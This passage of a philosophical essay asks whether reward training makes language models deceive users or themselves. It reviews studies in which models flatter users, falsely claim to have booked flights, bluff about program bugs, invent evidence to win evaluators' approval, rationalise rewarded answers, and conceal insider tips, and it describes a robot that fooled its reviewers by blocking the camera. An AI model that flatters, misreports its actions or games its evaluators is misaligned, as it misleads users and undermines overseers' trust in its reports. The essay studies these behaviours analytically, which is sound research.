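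Butlin avoids the problem by saying that selection acts on populations, learning acts on systems, and either can create functions. He accepts that something else must then rule out cases in which a thing lasts because of its effects but has no function. In a well-known example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a gas hose leaks, and the leak lasts because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it. Nobody thinks the leak has the function of poisoning repairmen. Garson's population requirement excludes the leak, but so does Shea's requirement of learning from feedback. The poisoning prevents the leak from being mended but doesn't otherwise change it, whereas feedback shapes how a model behaves, so a model would have become blunt if its raters had preferred blunt criticism.

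The idea that selection requires a population seems a weak reason to deny that trained models have functions. An animal that learns to pull a lever also has only one brain, and its lever-pulling was a standard example of a learned function before anyone applied the theory to language models. Someone who insists on a population has to find one inside the animal, perhaps among its synapses or competing habits. If the animal's competing habits count as a population, it is hard to see why a model's competing dispositions wouldn't.

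### Which part has the function?

A round of training may change billions of weights by tiny amounts, and each weight helps to produce many different answers, so no single weight is *for* flattery. But the disposition these changes produce together can have a function as a whole, just as an animal's height can have a function even though it results from many genes with small effects.

This is enough for Krstić's definition, which concerns actions, but it may not be enough for Smith, who would need to find something in the model that does the distorting and is distinguishable from what it distorts.

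Researchers can sometimes find distinct working parts in a model even though its weights are entangled. In an experiment Williams describes, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick studied how models name capital cities. At certain stages of processing, a model's activity changed from a pattern that would have produced "Poland" to one that produced "Warsaw", and the change amounted to adding a particular list of numbers. When they added the same list while the model was processing other countries, it tended to produce "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. Sometimes adding the list only made the right city more likely, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

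Suppose researchers found a similar list of numbers that turned criticism into praise. They would know what it did, but not whether that was its function. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes a related point about theories that use an internal state's history of selection to explain what it represents. Such theories assume that other parts of the system already make organised use of the state, so they can't explain how that organisation arose. In a model, researchers can at least test whether the organisation exists by changing the state and checking the effects downstream. They would then have to check the model's history to see whether reward training had created the state, strengthened it or left it unchanged.

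A pattern's survival through training doesn't by itself show that it has a function. In animals, a trait that no longer helps tends to decay over many generations as mutations accumulate. A model's weights don't mutate, so a pattern that makes no difference to the score may stay as it was (though some training programs shrink all the weights slightly at every step). Developers also often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point during reward training, and Shapira and colleagues include this penalty in their analysis. The penalty protects old dispositions regardless of their effects. A habit of flattery could therefore survive reward training simply because changing it would have incurred the penalty, and surviving for that reason wouldn't give it a function.

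### Imitation and accompaniment

A language model learns much of what it does by imitating human writing, before anyone rewards its answers. Williams notes that training at this stage depends on whether a continuation is likely, not whether it is true. Training can therefore leave a model repeating a popular myth just because the myth matches what people write, not because repeating it misleads anyone.

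Shea considers a human parallel, in which people sometimes copy a behaviour without getting any feedback. Learning from feedback then gives the behaviour no function, but it may already have one if it spread through their family or society because of its effects. Flattery in human writing may have spread this way. On Millikan's definition, copies can inherit a function, so a model that picked up flattery from people might inherit the function of misleading readers.

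Models also learn from other models. Butlin describes a "mimic" that learns by example to copy the behaviour of a system trained by reward. He denies that the mimic is an agent, because its own training was never sensitive to later rewards. Functions may pass from one model to another more easily than goals do. If one model flatters because flattery misled its raters, and a second flatters because it copied the first, then the second still flatters partly because flattery misled people.

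Reward training can also give a function to something that began as imitation. Shapira and colleagues stress that the pressure of reward amplifies biases but does not create them. In their mathematical model, training multiplies the probability of each answer y by an amount that depends on its reward, r(y), and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β × r(y))

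Here β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. A kind of behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(β × r(y)) in the original model. The Price equation in evolutionary biology describes the same relation, with reproductive success in place of e^(β × r(y)).

Neither version distinguishes traits that earned the reward from traits that merely accompanied it. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering and half are accurate, and raters give 0.3 extra to long answers but nothing extra for flattery. If 80 per cent of the flattering answers are long, but only 20 per cent of the accurate ones are, the flattering answers will earn an average bonus of 0.24 and the accurate ones 0.06. Flattery will then spread as if it earned 0.18 more than accuracy. In Sober's terms, there is selection *for* length, because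 length earns the bonus, and selection *of* flattery, because flattering answers tend to be long.

### Evidence that a disposition lasted because it misled

Researchers could begin by giving raters pairs of answers that match in length, warmth and everything else except whether they endorse the user's mistake. In the example above, the difference in reward would vanish, which would show that flattery had only accompanied length. Researchers would also need to look at the whole range of scores, not just the averages. Suppose accurate answers always score 1, while nine in ten flattering answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Flattering answers average only 0.5, so weak training makes them rarer. But in Shapira and colleagues' formula, training with β at 1 makes them more common, because of the few that score 5. Researchers would then have to find out how those few differ from the rest.

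Raters might also reward agreement whether the user is right or wrong. Training would still at least have favoured agreement that goes beyond the evidence, rather than producing falsehoods only incidentally, because an agreeable model can gain an advantage over an accurate one only where their answers differ. Similarly, a person with an inflated opinion of himself can gain an advantage over someone with an accurate one only where the inflation makes a difference.

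Even then, flattery might succeed by pleasing raters without misleading them, since people can enjoy praise they know is exaggerated. To tell which is happening, researchers could tell half of the raters how good each poem is, perhaps by giving them the independent verdicts of several poets. If only the uninformed raters prefer the flattering answers, the answers are rewarded because they mislead. If informed raters prefer them just as strongly, the false belief is a by-product. When the score comes from a second model trained to imitate raters, there is no person to mislead, so researchers would have to find out why the original raters preferred such answers.

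These comparisons show what earns reward, but not yet that this explains how the finished model behaves. To test whether it does, researchers could go back to the copy saved before reward training and train it under a different reward, based entirely on informed raters, with everything else the same. If flattery grew just as much, misleading people was not the reason it grew. If it grew only when raters could be misled, and did so in repeated runs, that would be very good evidence that the disposition to flatter has the function of misleading them. Researchers can't get this evidence for people, because it would require rerunning human evolution with listeners who can't be fooled.

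Self-deception would also require an error inside the model, and that error would have to last because of its effects. Pinker's objection that selection acts only on what an organism does applies especially here. If a model that represents the poem as bad and a model that represents it as good write the same praise, a score based only on the answer will be the same for both. An internal error could help earn reward only by changing the answers, for example by making the praise more convincing. Researchers could test this by correcting the error inside the model at various stages of training and seeing whether the scores fell. If the scores stayed the same, the error would be a side effect, like the noise of the heart.

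## Distortion that reward produces in language models

Reward may distort only a model's answer. In other cases, it may also distort the reasoning that many models write before they answer, or the internal estimate, which is what the model's internal states indicate about the question.

Language models also learn errors from imitating human writing. To attribute an error to reward, researchers therefore need to compare the model with the version from before reward training, and not every study does this.

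### Flattering and misleading answers

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

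OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's new memory feature made the flattery worse, and that OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI could inspect its own training, so its explanation deserves some weight. But it had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

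An earlier experiment isolated the effect of such ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

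Before this training, the model had behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy clients rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and gave them bad advice, while still giving the others sensible advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy. The experiment shows what exploitable feedback can do to a model, but because language models played the users, it doesn't measure how much of that feedback real users give.

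In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers before and after reward training. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

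For the reading task, the researchers tried two rewards, one that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and one that imitated the general preferences of visitors to a website that compares chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in evaluators' approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
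|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but evaluators approved more of them. In the first reading task, evaluators judged the trained model's answers less accurately than they would have by guessing at random. The trained model supported its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programs became harder to read. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of these errors, but the people who rate answers for ordinary reward training usually have limited time too.

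Later training can also reduce flattery. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tested how often models agreed with a user's false belief. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B did so 39 per cent of the time. Its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base but updated later training, did so 3.5 per cent of the time. In contrast, training on preferences increased sycophancy in Mistral-7B, and the resulting model, Zephyr-7B, was 3.6 times as sycophantic.

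These rates depend heavily on the test. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites one study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100 per cent of the time, and another in which they supported either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose account they were given. A low score on one test therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped flattering people. Shapira and colleagues propose a training method that keeps the model as close as possible to the result of ordinary reward training without letting sycophancy rise above its starting level.

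### When a guess pays

Reward can also make a model sound more certain than it should. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues argued that scoring answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) traces the underlying rule to C. Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and "I don't know" earns a points. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns on average

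p − λ(1 − p)

The guess pays when this is greater than a. Rearranging gives

p > (a + λ) / (1 + λ)

Under right-or-wrong scoring, λ and a are both zero, so a guess raises the expected score if it has any chance of being right. On a question with four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 points on average, and admitting ignorance scores zero. If a wrong answer loses a third of a point, the threshold becomes (1/3)/(4/3), or 25 per cent, and a blind guess also scores zero on average. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75 per cent.

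A student who answers a test question at random doesn't misjudge his chances of being right, and a model that guesses may also have an accurate internal estimate of its chances. But if the model states its guess as confidently as it states well-supported claims, it gives the reader a false impression of how likely the guess is to be right.

The rule describes which answer scores best, but training might not find that answer. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a related rule by training small models to judge whether programs contained bugs. The answer "correct" always earned b points, even for a buggy program, so a model could score by bluffing. The answer "buggy" earned r points, but only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed.

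If the examples work with probability p, honesty earns pr on average and the bluff earns b. For one of the coding models, p was 0.735 before reward training. If r and b had both been 1 point, that model would have earned an average of 0.735 points by being honest and 1 point by bluffing.

Bottman and Oblomkov compared pr with b for two coding models, several versions of a model that solved logic puzzles, and a model that could answer "I don't know" to school mathematics problems. They defined collapse as the model giving the honest verdict in at most 20 per cent of the relevant cases. Honesty never ended in collapse when pr was greater than b at the start, but it collapsed in nearly every condition when pr was well below b.

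They also ran a control in which honest answers earned their reward at random, with the same probability as the model's initial success rate. The average reward was therefore the same at first, but getting better at the task earned nothing extra. On one set of logic puzzles, with pr slightly below b, honesty collapsed in all four models trained this way. In four others, whose proofs a program checked, honesty fell to between 6 and 48 per cent but later recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent. Because checking rewarded correct proofs, training improved the honest attempts until they earned more reward than bluffing.

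A larger reward for honesty didn't always help. When pr was three times b, the two coding models started to report bugs that weren't there. Before reward training, they had called 80 and 74 per cent of the correct programs correct, but afterwards only 45 and 52 per cent. So reward can push a model's verdicts too far in either direction. The models had at most 3.8 billion weights, and nobody knows whether the same threshold holds for much larger ones.

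### Reasoning that fits the answer

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning, which people often take as a record of how it reached its conclusion, could leave out factors that had influenced the answer. Such reasoning is *unfaithful* because it doesn't match the process that produced the answer.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied a different fault, which they call motivated reasoning. Such reasoning supports a conclusion fixed in advance by emphasising the points in its favour and downplaying the rest. It can be entirely faithful to the process that produced the answer, since that process may itself have been biased.

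Researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In each of the other four, they rewarded it for one kind of recommendation: the safer of two options, the riskier one, the sooner of two payoffs or the later one. After training, they gave each model a set of written principles that opposed what it had learned. For example, a model that had learned to recommend quick payoffs had to follow principles that favoured long-term benefit.

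Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, and their reasoning increasingly twisted the principles to fit the answer they had learned to give. One model reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism.

A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples from one setting, and agreed with Gemini exactly on 27 and to within one point on 46. This agreement is reassuring, but the answer the reasoning favoured was visible to both Gemini and the researcher, so they may have judged an argument strained partly because it led to an answer that broke the principles.

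In four of the five settings, the instructions also asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which strongly encourages it to rationalize that answer. When the researchers told the models only to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less steadily. They ran each experiment only once, so some differences between settings may be due to chance.

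The excuses could persuade another model. Howe and Carroll had an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B check whether answers broke the principles. As training went on, the copy more often caught a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. Gemini made this mistake in no more than 2 of about 60 cases.

The principles were absent during training, so no excuse about them had ever earned a reward. The models had learned to prefer certain answers, and the excuses appeared when they had to reconcile those answers with new instructions. Williams and colleagues saw similar distortion when they let their models reason in a private scratchpad, although those models had been trained without written reasoning. In both experiments, then, reward shaped the excuses only indirectly, by shaping the answers.

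Reasoning can also make models more honest. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work when telling the truth would mean losing a pay rise. When the models had to answer at once, the honest option was more probable about 80 per cent of the time. They were more likely to recommend honesty when they reasoned first, and the effect generally grew as the required reasoning increased from 1 sentence to 4, 16 and 64. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

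The arguments in the written reasoning don't seem to explain this. Yuan and colleagues removed the final decision from Gemma 27B's reasoning and asked another model to predict it. The second model was right about 97 per cent of the time when the decision was honest, but only about 53 per cent when it was deceptive, which is close to guessing. The reasoning before a deceptive choice often read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

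Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. Rewording the question or adding random noise to the model's internal activity turned many deceptive answers into honest ones but seldom did the reverse. If so, anything that disturbs the model, including long reasoning, would tend to move it towards honesty. But they didn't compare the models with versions that had no reward training, so they can't tell whether reward made deception less stable or honesty more stable.

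In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play simple games in which one player could send the other a message about its own move. All 18 misreported their moves in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more when it could win them points. Models that scored better on reasoning tests tended to misreport more often.

The two findings are compatible because Yuan and colleagues varied how long the same model reasoned, while Taylor and Bergen compared models that differed in size and training as well as reasoning ability. The kind of dishonesty also matters. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Bullshit* that asking models to reason first increased *paltering* (misleading people with true statements). In GPT-4o-mini, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. A model that reasons first may advise someone to admit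 that a colleague did the work, yet still describe a product misleadingly.

### How researchers read an internal estimate

The simplest way to read an internal estimate is to ask the model a multiple-choice question and look at the probability it assigns to each option. If "true" gets a probability of 0.8, researchers take 0.8 as the model's estimate. But this probability is part of the model's output, which reward training adjusts directly. Training the model to say "true" more often might raise the probability without changing anything deeper in the network.

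A linear probe looks further inside. As a model processes a statement, each stage of the network produces a long list of numbers, x. Researchers record these lists for many statements whose truth they already know, and then look for a list of weights, w, and a constant, c, such that

estimate = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + c))

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here w·x means multiplying each number in x by its weight and adding the results. Once researchers have found w and c, they can apply the formula to new statements.

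*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fitted probes on 400 examples from each of four sets of statements, and kept only the stages of the network where a probe separated true from false almost perfectly. It also checked whether a probe fitted on three of the sets worked on the fourth, because a probe can pick up on a topic or style of wording that happens to correlate with truth. It then applied the probes unchanged to later versions of the model.

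Freezing a probe is also risky, because training can change how a network stores information. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) examined how a model's internal activity distinguished reasoning tasks from tasks that only required recalling facts. The distinction remained after reward training, but it lay in a different direction in the network's activity. The similarity between the old and new directions averaged only about 0.45, where 1 would mean no change. If the distinction between true and false shifts in the same way, a frozen probe could fail even though the model still encodes that distinction.

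Researchers can refit the probe after training, but it may then detect information that the model no longer uses. They still have to change the model's internal activity to find out whether its answers depend on what a probe detects, whether or not the probe was refitted.

### The estimate or the report?

Liang and colleagues used the simpler method, reading internal estimates from the probabilities of multiple-choice answers. They studied models acting as shopping assistants, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The customer wanted a certain feature, such as a high screen resolution. According to the assistant's private information, the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or might have had it.

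Before the training, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8 per cent of cases where it had information to the contrary, and in 20.9 per cent of cases where the information was missing. After the training, the figures were 67.9 and 84.5 per cent. The share of answers with the top satisfaction rating also rose, to more than 80 per cent.

To find out whether the estimates had changed as well, Liang and colleagues devised a "Bullshit Index", after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. It is

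index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's internal estimates and its claims. An index near 0 means that the claims closely follow the estimates, or systematically reverse them, as a consistent liar's would. An index near 1 means that the claims have almost nothing to do with the estimates.

Suppose a model's estimates for four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it calls the first two true and the others false, the index is about 0.01. If it instead calls the first and third true, the index is about 0.86. Reward training raised the shopping models' index by 0.285, and Liang and colleagues concluded that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

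The index is an imperfect measure of indifference, because it also rises when a model lowers its standard for saying "true" but its claims still follow its estimates. If the model in the example calls the first three statements true and only the last one false, the index rises from 0.01 to about 0.35. Training that rewards good news might well lower the standard in this way. In either case, the reports changed more than the estimates did, provided that the multiple-choice probabilities are a fair measure of the estimates.

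Pandey studied *attention heads*, the components inside a language model that carry information from one part of a text to another. He ranked the heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users' correct and mistaken opinions. In twelve models, between 40 and 87 per cent of the top heads appeared on both lists. He concluded that when models flatter, they register the user's error and agree anyway.

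His best evidence comes from switching off the shared heads in a small model, Gemma-2-2B. Its rate of sycophancy rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy in judging facts barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. The heads therefore seem to help the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user, and it can judge facts without them. The test is less informative for Qwen3-8B, because that model's accuracy was 50 per cent both before and after, which is no better than guessing if half of the statements were true.

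Pandey also compared models before and after further training. Meta's new training cut sycophancy sharply, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. This shows that the signal can persist through training that reduces flattery. Zephyr-7B is more relevant to reward-shaped distortion because its training increased flattery. The correlation between the two rankings barely changed in that case, from 0.846 to 0.848. But the heads could have kept the same functions even if training shifted the estimates they help produce.

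A model may give a misleading answer without having an accurate estimate to conceal. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had been almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs on a secret cue. It did no better than chance on their own models' misleading answers. The probe may have measured the wrong thing, since nobody had planted the errors in these models. But these were also small models answering hard questions, and they may simply have got the answers wrong and argued well for them.

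Bottman and Oblomkov tested more directly whether reward changes the estimate. They gave the model facts and rules in logic puzzles and asked whether a conclusion followed. They fitted a probe before reward training, froze it, and applied it to ten models that had since learned to say that conclusions followed when they didn't.

The probe could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. In 92 to 99 per cent of random pairs with one puzzle of each kind, it gave the higher score to the puzzle whose conclusion followed. But the scores for the other kind had risen, so with the cutoff that the researchers had set before training, the probe now classed 55 to 98 per cent of the false conclusions as true, much as the models did in their answers. In models that had stayed honest or recovered, the same probe and cutoff were right at least 91 per cent of the time.

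Bottman and Oblomkov conclude from this that the models were bluffing, because they still represented the truth, but that is only one reading of the result. Although the probe's scores for true and false conclusions still differed, if the score is the model's estimate of whether a conclusion is true, reward training had pushed that estimate towards the rewarded answer. The probe may also partly detect the verdict the model is about to give. Before reward training, the verdict and the truth would usually have matched, so a probe fitted then could have learned to detect either.

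One way to decide between these readings is to give the collapsed models another task that depends on the same information. For example, researchers could ask them to list everything that follows from the facts, without asking them to judge any particular conclusion. If the models left out the false conclusion, reward would seem to have changed only their report. If they included it and drew further conclusions from it, that would be much better evidence that reward had changed their estimate too.

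## Trained models judged by the definitions

Even if reward changes a model's internal estimate, the model may not have deceived itself. Park, Goldstein and colleagues suggested in *AI Deception* (2023) that self-deception "may have begun to emerge" in the reasoning that language models write. Their evidence came from Turpin and colleagues' experiments on unfaithful reasoning. In one experiment, the right option was (a) in all the earlier examples, and the model then made up convoluted arguments for choosing (a) again.

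In another example, GPT-3.5 had to say who was trying to buy drugs, a Black man or a White woman. When the man asked about prices and the woman fidgeted with her pockets, the model reasoned that someone who asks about prices may be looking to buy. When the two swapped roles, it reasoned that someone who fidgets may be looking for money. It chose the man both times and never gave his race as a reason.

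A person who reasoned like this might well be deceiving himself about his own prejudice. But Park and colleagues concede that self-deception is hard to distinguish from ordinary error, and their definition of deception doesn't help, because it covers only systematically causing false beliefs *in others*, as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. GPT-3.5's explanations could certainly give a reader a false idea of how it chose a suspect, but for the model to deceive itself, something in the model would also have to be wrong.

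The experiments don't show that reward produced the explanations, either. The preference for (a) came from the examples in the prompt, and the choice of suspect may have come from stereotypes in the text the model learned to imitate.

### Definitions that need two parties

Later definitions of AI deception mostly cover systems that mislead someone else. In a survey also called *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count a signal as deceptive if the receiver's response benefits the sender, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's. If the sender and receiver are the same system, the last condition requires a belief to differ from itself.

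*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a definition by Ward and colleagues that has the same problem. S deceives T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the claim, and S does not believe it. If S and T are the same person, that person must both believe the claim and not believe it, which is the contradictory version of the static paradox. The paper calls this definition functional, although its first clause requires an intention. The paper's own version for algorithms replaces believing a claim with acting as though it were true, so a self-deceiving algorithm would have to both act as though the claim were true and not act that way, which is also a contradiction.

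Taylor and Bergen also call their definition functional, meaning that a false message would serve the prompt's instructions if a trusting reader acted on it. A model that bluffs in a game because the rules reward bluffing meets this definition whether or not training ever rewarded bluffing. For Smith and Krstić, a function depends on history, so their definitions could apply to a single model without requiring it to disagree with itself.

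### Smith's clauses

Smith requires a tracking component, whose function is to represent some matter accurately. A probe that separates true statements from false ones doesn't show that a model has one, because the model's internal activity could carry information about truth without having that function, just as the heart makes noise without having the function of making noise. A better candidate would be a component that reward strengthened because it led to correct answers. Training on logic puzzles could produce one if a program checks the proofs, because a model that registers whether a conclusion follows will then get more reward.

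In the case of the bad poem, the model may have no such component. If raters rewarded praise, and the model otherwise learned about poems from what people write about them, the only function of its internal estimate might be to predict what people would say. Raising that estimate would then not corrupt any record of how good the poem was.

The poem is also new, so training can't have favoured an accurate estimate of that particular poem. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which applies functional theories of meaning to AI systems, mentions a similar worry about people, who can think about iPads although iPads played no part in human evolution. Millikan's derived functions offer an answer, since a component with the function of judging poems has the derived function of judging this one.

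Smith also requires a distorting component, whose function is to make the tracking component go wrong. A disposition to flatter that exists to mislead raters would qualify only if it also distorted the model's own estimate.

Reward could also produce a false estimate without creating a distorting component. Suppose training changes the weights that produce the estimate until it is always too high. Like Pinker's inaccurate thermostat, the model would then contain no part that misleads another part. If training keeps rewarding high estimates, producing them may eventually become the estimating component's function. Its function would then no longer be to produce accurate estimates, and the model would lack the tracking component that Smith's definition requires. So the more thoroughly reward reshapes the estimate, the less the result may resemble self-deception as Smith defines it.

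His last requirement is that the tracking component go wrong *because* the distorting component performs its function. Training a model to say "true" more often might raise its estimate only because the same weights affect both its answers and its estimate. That would be a mistake without deception, as when the orchid's patch dazzles a wasp. Researchers would have to show that a component persisted because it raised the estimate, and that the estimate becomes accurate again when they switch the component off.

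No experiment so far shows all of this. Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models come closest, but nobody has identified a separate component that caused the change in the models' probe scores.

### Does a model have a motive?

Krstić doesn't require two components, because his definition is about actions. But the action must result from a desire, an emotion or an interest, or be part of a strategy, which may be nonconscious. He says this condition needs no particular elaboration. That may be true for people, but the condition does need elaboration for language models.

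Park and colleagues think there are good arguments that some AI systems have beliefs and goals, because we need such states to explain what the systems do. One of their examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. After a technical failure took CICERO offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. A goal of winning other players' trust would explain this excuse, but so might imitation of how people explain their absences. On Butlin's stricter account, a model that learned only from separate rewards for single answers would not have a goal. It is also unclear whether a model has an interest in reward, since a high score changes its weights without clearly benefiting it.

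That leaves a nonconscious strategy. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested whether two models, Gemma and Qwen, were sensitive to the effect of a misleading answer. Each played a trading system that had bought shares after a secret tip about a merger. A manager then asked whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. The preference for denying this was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, when the manager didn't already know about the tip.

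So whether the answer could mislead someone made a difference, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording. It was 59 and 25 points when the question was framed positively, but only 8 points and 1 point when it was framed negatively. In a more exploratory comparison, the instruction to maximise returns made both models more inclined to conceal the tip, even when concealment would lose them the gains. A strategy for making money should have made them less inclined to conceal it in that case.

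Krstić could say that a strategy need not be so well planned. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adapts a classification of animal deception that separates conditioned deception, which may be innate or learned, from the complex social deception seen in some primates and crows. A model that flatters because flattery earned reward seems to fit the conditioned kind. But if any such habit counts as a strategy, the bias that makes approaching sounds seem closer would probably count too, and the condition would exclude very little.

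If a model does have a strategy, it might meet Krstić's other conditions by writing praise that serves to mislead a user and then relying on that praise later in the conversation, like the salesman who comes to believe his own sales talk. Shkolnikov found that once a model's randomly chosen answer was in the conversation, its later answers followed that choice about 99 per cent of the time. But in that game the model had to choose one of ten options, and sticking to the choice was correct. A model that repeats its praise of a poem may likewise be staying consistent with what it wrote, without any change in its estimate of the poem.

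### Misleading the user

A model that flatters a user about a poem, while its own estimate of the poem stays the same, can deceive the user without deceiving itself. In Smith's general definition, the model corresponds to the orchid and the user to the wasp. The user has a capacity for judging poems accurately, and the model has a disposition to flatter. If that disposition persisted because it misled raters, and it now misleads the user in the same way, the model deceives the user. Smith's definition refers to organisms, but it relies on functions, so a trained model should qualify if learning can create functions in a single system.

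Park and colleagues describe a clear case in a simulated robot. Its trainers rewarded it when human reviewers thought it had grasped a ball. The reviewers watched from one angle, and the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to have grasped the ball. The robot had no awareness of the reviewers, but training reinforced the behaviour because it fooled them. The robot did not need a false representation of the ball's position, and it probably needed an accurate one to put its hand in the right place.

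Similarly, if the model's estimate of the poem stays low, its tracking component is working properly and nothing has misled the model, so the model meets neither definition of self-deception. Its behaviour is more like lying, though a lie would also require an intention.

A confident guess may not even deceive the user in this sense. When a program scores answers only as right or wrong, a model learns to guess because some guesses are right, not because its tone convinces anyone. Users may take the guess for knowledge, but their mistake is a by-product of that training. If human raters had rewarded the confident tone because it made them think the model knew the answer, misleading people could be the tone's function.

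Chen and colleagues draw a similar line for invented references. A model may invent a reference because it lacks the real one, and the invention may happen to please a user. They call it deception only if the model invents references consistently because doing so wins trust. They look for a false signal that becomes more likely when it is more useful, recurs and strengthens over time, and works by changing what people believe and do. Guessing under automatic scoring could easily have the first two features, but it lacks the third.

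A confident guess is a candidate for self-deception only if training also raises the model's estimate of its own chance of being right.

### Arguing for the rewarded answer

Written reasoning could mislead a reader, or it could mislead the model itself if later steps rely on it. Howe and Carroll's models made excuses that sometimes misled another model. But most of these excuses came after the model had stated its preferred answer, so they can't have produced that preference. None of the excuses had ever earned a reward, so any function of misleading they had must have come from a more general disposition to justify rewarded answers. Nobody has shown that training selected such a disposition because it misled anyone.

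Another difficulty is that a model can give reasons for an earlier choice it never made. Shkolnikov told models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run was in exactly the same state at that point, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own. When he later asked which option they had chosen, the models still named one, and their explanations fitted whichever option they had named.

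These explanations were invented, since there had been no earlier choice to misreport. The model that picked the Black man did make a choice, and his race influenced it, but the model may have nothing whose function is to track why it chose him. If so, the false explanation doesn't corrupt an internal record, and it isn't self-deception on Smith's definition. Krstić could still count it as self-deception, but only if giving such explanations has the function of misleading and the explanation then misleads the model. Turpin and colleagues' results show neither, so Park and colleagues' suggestion remains a comparison with human behaviour.

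*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training medium-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. The later effects were usually almost identical to those of training on true reasoning. This suggests that we shouldn't assume a model is deceived by every bad argument it writes, though the experiment didn't test the effects of reward.

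### When a false estimate would pay

A shifted internal estimate is the best candidate for self-deception in a model. Trivers's hypothesis suggests when reward might favour such a shift, but the argument that follows is an inference from it, not an experimental finding.

Suppose a model earns G when a judge believes its false answer and loses L when the judge catches it. The judge catches it with probability d₁ if only its report is false, and d₂ if its estimate is false too. The false estimate also causes errors in other tasks, which lose it c. Changing the estimate then earns more than changing only the report if

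(d₁ − d₂)(G + L) > c

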